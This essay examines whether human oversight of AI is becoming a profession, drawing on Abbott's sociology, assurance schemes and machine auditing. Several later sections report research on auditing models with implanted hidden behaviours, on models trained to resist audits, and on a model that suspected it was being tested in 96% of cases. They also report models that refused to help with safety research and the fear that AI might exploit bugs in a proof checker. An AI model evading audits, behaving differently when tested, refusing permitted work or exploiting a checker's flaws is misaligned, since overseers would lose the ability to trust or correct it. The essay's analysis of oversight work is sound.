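# Human oversight of AI as a profession once AI can audit AI

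## What makes an occupation a profession, and what is an AI overseer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to test AI systems, watch them in use, check what they produce and stop them when they go wrong. Companies, hospitals and governments pay people to do it, and some laws require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The occupation is young, and AI systems can now do a growing part of its work. One system can read another's logs, grade its answers, or try thousands of ways to make it misbehave.

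A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to sort loan applications and employs six people to audit it. Every quarter, the auditors check a sample of a few hundred decisions for mistakes and unfair patterns, then sign a report for the board. A software vendor offers the lender a machine checker, meaning an AI system or other program that examines the output or behaviour of an AI system. It would check every decision for a small fraction of the six salaries. The lender might turn the offer down or dismiss all six auditors. It might also keep one to sign the checker's reports, have all six audit the checker, or leave them doing their current work at lower pay. The quality of the checker will matter a lot, but occupations have lost work they did well and kept work that others could do for less. Much of the sociology of professions concerns how that happens.

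### The people who do the overseeing

A human overseer is someone whose job includes testing, monitoring, auditing, approving or stopping an AI system. At least four kinds of job fit that description, and they differ a good deal in what the overseer can do about a problem.

Raters score or compare a model's answers, usually against written guidelines, and developers use the scores to train or grade the model. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for example by coaxing private data out of it. Both groups report their findings but normally can't stop anything themselves. Operators supervise a system already in use, such as a radiologist who corrects AI-written reports or someone who watches driverless vehicles from a control room. They can override single outputs, sometimes with only seconds to do it. Independent auditors and evaluators work for an outside body and report to a client,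 a regulator or the public. Their power comes mostly from deciding what to sign. Safety staff inside AI companies design tests, investigate failures and advise on whether a model is fit for release. They can delay a release only as far as their employer lets them.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer or less severe.

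The definition allows technology to support the overseer, so a person who works mainly through a machine checker still qualifies. A machine checker whose reports nobody reads does not qualify, however accurate it is. A person in the loop who doesn't make harm any less likely is doing the job badly by this standard. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst case to be an arrangement that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

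They also split the work into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. Systemic oversight deals with patterns over many cases, as when a designer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can fill several of these roles. Operators belong in the real-time layer, and much in-house safety work belongs in the systemic one. Raters, red-teamers and outside auditors fit less neatly because they monitor while somebody else intervenes. The four kinds of overseer may not make up one occupation, let alone a profession.

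### What Abbott meant by a profession

The sociologist Andrew Abbott set out a theory of professions in *The System of Professions* (1988), which researchers have since applied to nurses, accountants, librarians and cancer specialists. Its central idea is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised control over a kind of work. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of nurse prescribing, uses Abbott's phrase to define professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases".

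Abstract knowledge is mainly what makes an occupation a profession in Abbott's sense. It lets the occupation redefine its problems and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity. Licences and ethics codes matter less, because almost any occupation can get them. *The professions as an object of study* quotes Abbott's examples of beauticians, who have licences, and estate agents, who have codes. So the credentials and auditing bodies now appearing around AI oversight would not by themselves make it a profession.

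Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes his plainer version, that a profession can "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". Suppose one of the lender's auditors finds that the system refuses applicants from one district unusually often. Diagnosis means deciding whether the problem is, for example, a gap in the training data or a real difference in the risk of default. Inference means working out what will follow and what might help, in a case that no manual quite covers. Treatment is the remedy, such as retraining the model or withdrawing it from that district.

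A profession's practitioners are supported by an academic branch, which develops the ideas, trains newcomers and looks for new methods. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, stress that this branch also gives practitioners legitimacy by tying their judgments to science and rational method. An outsider who copies the practitioners' procedure still lacks the standing to explain why it is the right one.

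That defence weakens as the work becomes routine. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, highlights his history of library cataloguing, an esoteric skill that passed down to clerical staff once librarians had codified it. Abbott advised letting such work go early. Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, cite his point that professionals need to pass "dangerously routine work" to assistants if their remaining work is to look expert.

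Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, takes another warning from Abbott, that a claim over an object doesn't last as long as a claim over an activity, because objects change or disappear. By that reasoning, people whose expertise is in judging whether an automated decision is safe to rely on have a better chance of outlasting a particular kind of AI model than people who present themselves as experts on that model.

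### Claims and settlements

An occupation can claim jurisdiction in the workplace, before the public and in law, usually in that order, according to Nnona. In the workplace, it starts doing the job, often where the incumbents have neglected it. English physicians served the middle and upper classes, so surgeons and apothecaries built their practices among the many people left unserved, and had won a share in medicine by the end of the nineteenth century. Before the public, an occupation argues that its way of understanding the problem is the right one. In law, it asks a legislature, court or agency for a licence, a monopoly or a right to payment. Psychologists made all three claims. They began by administering mental tests, then used the universities to argue for a larger part in diagnosis and treatment, and eventually gained government recognition as independent providers.

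A claim can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the work. Accountants spent years pressing for joint practices with lawyers, and by June 2001 committees or task forces in twelve American jurisdictions had approved the idea. After Enron and the accounting scandals that followed, far fewer people trusted accountants, though they knew as much about business as before. By April 2003 only seven jurisdictions were still taking steps towards approval, and twenty-five states had rejected the idea.

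Most contests end in less than full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists the five limited settlements that Abbott distinguished. The table shows them alongside outright victory.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation holds the work alone | Psychotherapists took over personal problems from the clergy |
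| Subordination | One occupation directs others, which do part of the work | German nurses work under the authority of doctors |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group keeps control of the knowledge and lets others practise | Doctors, pharmacists and nurses jointly write a protocol, and individual nurses supply medicines under it |
| Division of labour | Two occupations hold separate parts as equals | Architects and engineers share the work of building houses |
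| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or partly modify what another does | Clergy interpret the meaning of an illness that doctors have defined |
| Client differentiation | Different practitioners serve different clients | English physicians served the well-off, and apothecaries served many of the rest |

Nurse prescribing shows how differently professions can divide control of the same task. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries where nurses could prescribe, in some cases independently and in others only under a doctor's supervision. Where a wish for efficiency drove the change, nurses seemed to gain wider rights. That should worry human overseers a little, since the case for cheap machine audits is almost entirely about efficiency. The parallel is loose, though, because nurses were trained, licensed people who could answer for a prescription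 themselves.

### Why one change moves several occupations

Abbott studied professions together because one group's exclusive control of work shuts others out, so a change in one group's boundary affects its neighbours. In Nnona's summary, the process starts with a disturbance, such as a new technology, a new law, a new form of business or a change in what the public respects. The disturbance creates a new kind of work or weakens a group's control over existing work. A profession that takes on this work may give up some of its other work, which another group can then take over. The effects weaken with distance from the original disturbance.

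American tax work began this way. Federal legislation early in the twentieth century created a field that no profession controlled, and accountants, lawyers and tax advisers all entered it. Each group ended up with a niche, though they kept disputing the boundaries. Nnona also sketches a partly imaginary case in which doctors learn to operate without a scalpel, using scans to aim intense energy. Radiologists, who already manage such energy sources, could then displace surgeons, and robotics engineers could displace both.

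AI oversight is new work of the same kind. Software testers, accountants, lawyers, statisticians and doctors can each make a case for doing part of it. A machine checker would therefore put pressure on overseers as a group and also change how the work is divided among them. If the lender's new software does the statistical testing, the statistician on the audit team loses work, and the lawyer who explains the results to a regulator may well gain some.

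### Task, authority and income

Jurisdiction combines things that can vary independently. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, separate "who does what" from "who says you have to". Swedish nurses, many of them in community posts, have a high degree of autonomy that German nurses lack, although the two countries have similar ratios of nurses to doctors (2.9 in Sweden and 3.0 in Germany).

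An occupation can give up a task and keep authority over it. Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres, all of whom used or oversaw AI tools that outline the healthy organs near a tumour so that the radiation beam can spare them. Staff used to draw these outlines by hand, on up to a hundred image slices per scan. The software now draws them, but an oncologist still has to approve every outline and the treatment plan. Staff liked the arrangement very much, which Baeza and colleagues explain as a partial discard, in which people handed over the tedious part and kept the judgment and the signature. It helped that these departments had more patients waiting, so staff could use the saved hours to treat them. Staff in a department with a fixed caseload might have been less happy with the change.

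Conversely, an overseer may keep reading every output after a manager has taken over deciding what to do with it. This is close to the case Gaube and colleagues warn about, in which the person is still answerable but can no longer act.

A profession's income can change separately from its authority and its task. For psychologists, approval for payment by third parties such as insurers was a separate gain from recognition of their skill. According to Nnona, the common explanation for accountants' pursuit of legal work was that auditing had declined as a source of revenue, although auditors had kept their authority to audit. In the lender's case, if a single auditor stays to sign the machine's report, that auditor keeps the formal authority but loses nearly all of the task, and five colleagues lose their incomes. If all six auditors stay on at half pay, they keep the task and perhaps the authority.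 A survey limited to whether humans were still "in the loop" would record both outcomes as the same.

### A machine makes no claim of its own

Abbott built his theory from the history of human occupations in England, France and America over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, whose members organised to get work, status and pay. A machine checker has no career or professional association, and it doesn't petition legislatures. When Baeza and colleagues write that the AI tools they studied "make a claim on this task", the claim belongs to whoever sells the tool or decides to install it.

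The law mostly takes the same view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many professional statutes attach their duties to a registered natural person, so those duties don't apply to AI systems. The amendment it sketches would also register AI systems, but would tie each one to a registered individual who answers for it, so a person would still hold the jurisdiction.

Applying Abbott's theory here means asking whose claim to the work the machine serves. It could serve a vendor, a manager who wants to spend less, or another profession, such as accountants who use machine checkers to do technical audits they could not do before. Overseers could also buy the machine themselves and use it to do more oversight. The answer affects what sort of settlement is possible, because two professions can bargain over a boundary for decades, but a purchasing department does not have to bargain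 with the auditors at all unless a law or contract requires it.

The theory was never much use for forecasting, even when all the rivals were human. According to the 2019 review of Abbott's book, the theory has a great many factors and no formula for weighing them, so a reader can see where a contest is likely to break out but not who will win it.

Jappe and colleagues argue that experts in measuring research by counting citations lost control of their field, though no rival profession took it over. They collected 169 new citation metrics introduced since 1972 and found that outsiders and marginal groups had contributed as many as the leading research centres. This suggests that no community of specialists had the standing to rule on which metrics were sound. Universities and funders still wanted numbers, and the companies that own the citation databases supplied them. By choosing which metrics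 to distribute, these companies came to set the working standard of good research. That last claim is the researchers' interpretation, since their study measured how open the field was. If they are right, the specialists lost control to companies selling metrics, and universities and funders had no profession that could tell them when a metric was wrong.

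## Is AI oversight a profession yet?

AI oversight does not yet meet most of the usual criteria for a profession, though several groups are working on them. The criteria are an agreed body of knowledge, training, credentials, a code of conduct with penalties, independence from the people it judges, and legal recognition. Abbott thought licences and codes mattered less than abstract knowledge. They still matter to a lender choosing an auditor, because without them the lender has little to rely on except the auditor's own claims.

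AI assurance is the part of the occupation closest to being a profession. It involves measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system deserves trust, and includes audits, red-teaming and impact assessments. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people in Britain work in assurance, in a market worth about £1 billion in 2024. Plans to turn this work into a profession mostly cover auditors and evaluators, and hardly mention raters and operators.

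### What an auditor should know

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 people who worked in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and how much of each a person needs. Some of the knowledge also depends on the sector, since auditing lending systems requires an understanding of finance that auditing social media does not.

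Research on audit methods is no more settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. The aerospace industry has audited system integration since the 1960s. The review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after failures in how software, aircraft and pilot training fitted together. Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, added papers from their own collection, and kept 58 of the resulting 4,259 documents after screening.

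Only 26 of the 58 documents (44.8%) use the word "auditor", and most of those don't give the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. The audits involve at least ten kinds of participant, including developers, managers, outside vendors and end-users, who lead the audit in 39.7% of the documents. In one radiology project, a radiologist and a data scientist had to sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong. This seems a good way to find errors, but it leaves unclear which of them is the auditor and who answers for the result.

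About two-thirds of the documents only conceptualise or propose an audit (65.5% in the review's results, "over 66%" in its discussion). Together they contain more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing.

The numbers cover research that was already two years old when the review came out. They may also miss much commercial work, because the searches covered mainly academic sources. But a profession is supposed to get its abstract knowledge from its academic branch, and in AI oversight that branch has produced far more proposals than trials.

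The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Clients need someone with the standing to tell them which tools those are, and specialists in citation metrics never gained that standing in their own field.

### Training and certificates

"There's no university course for this," says Miller, a practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute. Miller learns from published standards, individual experts and software vendors' product demonstrations. Learning from the demonstrations is a little worrying, since vendors have an interest in what auditors come to regard as good practice.

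Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute similarly found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because suitable courses are expensive and few have much practical use. Programmes in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit teach some of the skills, but newcomers have no clear and accessible route into AI auditing.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals certifies data scientists. In September 2025 the UK government judged that the quality of such certificates was hard to establish. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make practice consistent enough to raise quality.

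Several newer schemes certify organisations rather than individual auditors. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Hackett (2026), in *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance*, reports that the product-testing firm TÜV SÜD has started an assurance programme for organisations that use AI. The media auditor ABC and its partner AAM now offer ethical AI certification to media and advertising companies. A company may soon find it easier to get its own AI practices certified than to check whether its auditor is competent.

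### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certify or register individuals, certify the procedures they use, or accredit their firms. It decided to start with individuals because technical standards for the procedures were still new, and certifying the procedures risked implying a consensus that didn't exist. Even for individuals, it thought setting up a regulated industry body straight away "may be premature".

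In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that auditors need from clients. People will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. The technology trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that demand for assurance exists "but the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet".

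Work on the code and the skills framework was still under way in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), and the field had no professional body to set and uphold standards. The UK government left certifying or registering individuals for later and set no date for it.

A voluntary code is weak because an AI auditor removed from the register can keep working for any client who doesn't ask about registration, whereas a doctor who loses their registration has to stop practising. Clients may be taking more interest in assurance, though. techUK reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. If those buyers insisted on registered auditors, an auditor removed from the register could lose work even without a law requiring registration.

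BCS would like registration to go further. In a BCS survey reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to be registered and held to independent standards. Half thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold those standards. BCS would gain members and influence if registration were required, so the survey is also the kind of public claim to jurisdiction that Abbott described.

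The law gives AI oversight little recognition as a profession. BCS notes that no single regulatory requirement sets out who inside an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and the work is often spread across risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams. The European Union has gone further by giving a role to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives facial recognition and fingerprint scanning as examples of AI systems that need such an assessment. But the designation belongs to the organisation and does not give individual auditors a licence they could keep after leaving. Proposals in the US Congress to license evaluators or place them inside AI companies are not yet law.

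### A regulator for the auditors

The most detailed plan for a full profession covers only the companies with the most advanced models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify those companies' safety and security claims using information the public can't see. Depending on the audit, that could include a model's internal workings, records of computing use, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

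Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a single organisation or small team works for a few weeks or months and largely takes the company's statements at face value. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, accredited auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, which costs $1 million or more. The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues regard the third as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible, and they describe all the prices as loose estimates.

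Auditors would need a basic accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with optional endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could take limited roles, such as technical analysis. This would bring in academics, who have many of the necessary skills, and give newcomers a way to learn. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. In Abbott's terms, this is subordination, because the accredited auditor directs experts who may know more about the model.

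The auditors would answer to a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which it would need to do to hire people who understand the industry.

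Such a body could fall under the influence of the people it regulates. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders significant representation on its board to prevent capture by AI companies or audit firms. To prevent capture by a single government, they propose that several governments appoint and remove board members and that the body's funding come from varied sources.

The auditors' independence is harder to protect. Lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit. A higher limit is realistic, but it would relax the rule in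 a market where losing one client would hurt an auditor most. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to stop companies from paying their auditors directly, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so it is partly a bid for work by the people who would do it. It is fairly restrained, though, because its independence rules would bind those same organisations. It also wouldn't reserve every task for people, since Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures automated wherever feasible. Accreditation would protect the lead auditor's responsibility much better than it would protect hours of routine testing.

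### Who else wants the work

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to come from several kinds of organisation, often working together. Each brings different expertise.

| Rival for the work | What it offers to know | Where its claim is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | How to check an organisation against a standard and report on it | AI has few settled standards to check against |
| Security testers | How to break into systems and find weaknesses | Theft and intrusion are only part of the risk |
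| Law firms | What the rules require and what counts as compliance | Testing a model needs technical help |
| Academic and specialist evaluators | How to measure what a model can do and make it misbehave | They are few, and need developers to give them access |
| Government institutes | Security risks, with possible access to secret information | Their remit may be narrow, as with the UK's AI Security Institute |

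Accountants have the clearest definition of assurance. Narayanan Vaidyanathan, a policy head at the accountancy body ACCA, says in its *AI security* that assurance "requires checks against a well-defined, and ideally, publicly available standard". On that view, accountants will be much better placed to provide assurance for AI once those standards exist. Until then, evaluators are better placed, because it is still unclear what to test for and much depends on the tester's skill.

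Agreed standards would help human overseers win recognition, and Groves and colleagues found support for standards among the people they interviewed. But some of those practitioners felt that standards limit what an audit can look into, and Brundage and colleagues worry about audits turning into box-ticking. An accountant's junior staff or a machine checker could also follow a detailed standard. Librarians lost cataloguing to clerks after codifying it. Overseers would probably be safer standardising the evidence and reporting while keeping some freedom over how to investigate, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues recommend.

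The founding members of the British consortium come mainly from computing, measurement, accreditation and quality management, and include no accounting or legal body. The consortium's skills framework may therefore make technical people central to work that the large accounting firms also want.

### Overseers on the payroll

Much of today's oversight comes from people who work for the company they are checking. Auditors call this a first-party audit. In a second-party audit, the checker works for a customer or other contractual partner, and in a third-party audit, the checker is at least nominally independent. Nearly 75% of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed were internal, largely because insiders have access to the data and the model.

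Insiders can examine more than outsiders can, but they are less free to report what they find. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. The paper's other example is Facebook, which reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

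Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 shows a different weakness. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced it on September 8 with a warning about unsafe development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up equity to leave and told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

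One resignation doesn't show how AI companies generally treat their safety staff. Hubinger's reply suggests that people at Anthropic can criticise the company in public and keep their jobs, which the Google researchers could not. But being free to criticise a release doesn't mean being able to stop it. Equity makes the position worse, because employees who hold it gain when the company does well and may lose it if they leave. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading an audit of it.

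Safety researchers who refuse to approve a model lack the licence and regulator, independent of their employer, that hospital pharmacists can cite when they refuse to approve a prescription. The researchers have an employment contract, and perhaps a public audience after resigning.

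## Which parts of oversight can machines already do?

AI systems can already do much of the work of finding faults in other AI systems, and they can repair some faults that people know how to measure. They are much less reliable at judging which problems matter. An overseer finds that something is wrong, judges what it means and decides what to do about it, which roughly matches Abbott's three steps of diagnosis, inference and treatment.

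### Finding that something is wrong

An AI auditing agent is a language model that can test another model without a person writing each question. Someone gives it access to the model being tested, the target, and a brief, such as to look for flattery or for anything worrying. The agent plans situations likely to bring out bad behaviour. It then runs the conversations, often playing the user and choosing each message based on the target's last reply. Afterwards the agent or a separate model scores the transcripts against written criteria. The agent follows up the worst ones and writes a report.

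The hypothetical lender's six auditors check a few hundred decisions a quarter. An auditing agent could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's district, and repeat the test after every software update.

In 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described three AI agents that audit other models in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. Another held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. The third was an open-ended investigator that could chat with a model, analyse data and inspect the model's internal workings. When asked to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had tampered with, it succeeded in only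 13% of its attempts. All three agents ran on models that are now well out of date.

Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, which lets researchers compare auditing tools on the same targets. Its investigator agent did best with tools that work from outside the target model, though tools that look inside it could help. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from made-up documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and training a model to resist audits made them harder still.

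An auditing agent's success rate on test models is a poor guide to how it will do on a commercial one. Researchers know which faults they planted in a test model, but nobody has a list of the faults that arose by accident in a commercial model. An auditor who finds three problems there, whether human or AI, can't tell how many others remain.

Automated systems can also monitor models in use. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested a new automated monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had taken actions it shouldn't have inside the company. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. This was a fairly easy test, because someone had already found the incidents.

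### When the model suspects a test

A pre-release audit is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same in the test as it will with customers. A model that detects signs of a test may behave more carefully than usual, and a clean result is then weak evidence about ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals people intend.

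The model may have behaved no differently when it considered the possibility of a test. To find out, an auditor would want to compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't, but it suspected one in 96% of cases, which leaves very few for comparison.

Replacing the auditing agent with a person doesn't solve this. If the model reacts to signs that a situation is artificial, such as an oddly neat dilemma, a human tester's scenarios are likely to contain those signs too. Access to real customer records would probably make the tests more convincing, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

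*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI that draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents. A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines pre-release audits most. Monitoring and incident investigation examine what the model did during real work, so they become more valuable as pre-release audits become harder to trust. That favours operators and incident investigators over auditors who see a model only before release.

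### What a machine can prove

In mathematics, machines can check work with near certainty, because they examine a finished text and don't have to predict behaviour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has far too many steps for a person to check by hand, so mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean and have a computer check it.

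Lean checks proofs with a small trusted program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it. Readers who trust the kernel do not need to read the proof itself.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after asking four questions. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

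| Question | How the communities answered it | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | They used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | People |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Machines |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the statements | Machines, after people had isolated the statement |
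| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof | Machines |

Machines did nearly all the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run many of the checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled without an error.

Even the kernel needs some checking. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and in the other programs that check its proofs. People worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug because that would be easier than finding a proof. Breitner had seen no system do this without being asked to. One response was to run many checkers written by different people, in the hope that they wouldn't share a bug. Another was to build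 checkers formally proven not to accept false proofs, and two of these were ready in time for the Riemann proof.

None of this helps if the statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that no natural numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed is zero cubed, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but a statement can also be true, provable and different from the one its author meant.

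A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the zero at once. Other statements are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, now has a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked a crucial part of those definitions. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

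The Riemann proof was easier to certify because experts had agreed on the statement before the proof arrived. AI overseers seldom have an agreed statement to check. The lender might be able to prove that its software never reads an applicant's religion, but the proof would be correct even if the applicant's postcode revealed it. No one has a formal definition of "treats applicants fairly" that lawyers, customers and statisticians would all accept. Where overseers can agree on a property and define it precisely, machines could do nearly all of the checking, and the valuable work would be choosing the property.

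### Judging what a finding means

A tester can find something and still not know whether it is a problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. The refusals might be harmless caution or a serious defect in a model that the lab wants to use for this research. More testing would show how often the models refuse, but somebody still has to decide how much the refusals matter.

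*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a related kind of judgment, the ability to tell a promising AI safety research proposal from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why a defence scores well in tests and then fails in use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

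The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none could be clearly distinguished from guessing.

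Newer models have not done better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test, found two newer models near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below chance may be noise, but it could also mean that the model tends to favor what the researchers dislike.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. This mattered less for pairs of proposals written for different questions, on which Fable 5 reached 69%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

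The 77% figure makes the human scores look more impressive than they are. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The test also rewards agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would work.

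*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from them. Instead of asking for opinions, it compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison has its own bias, since a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

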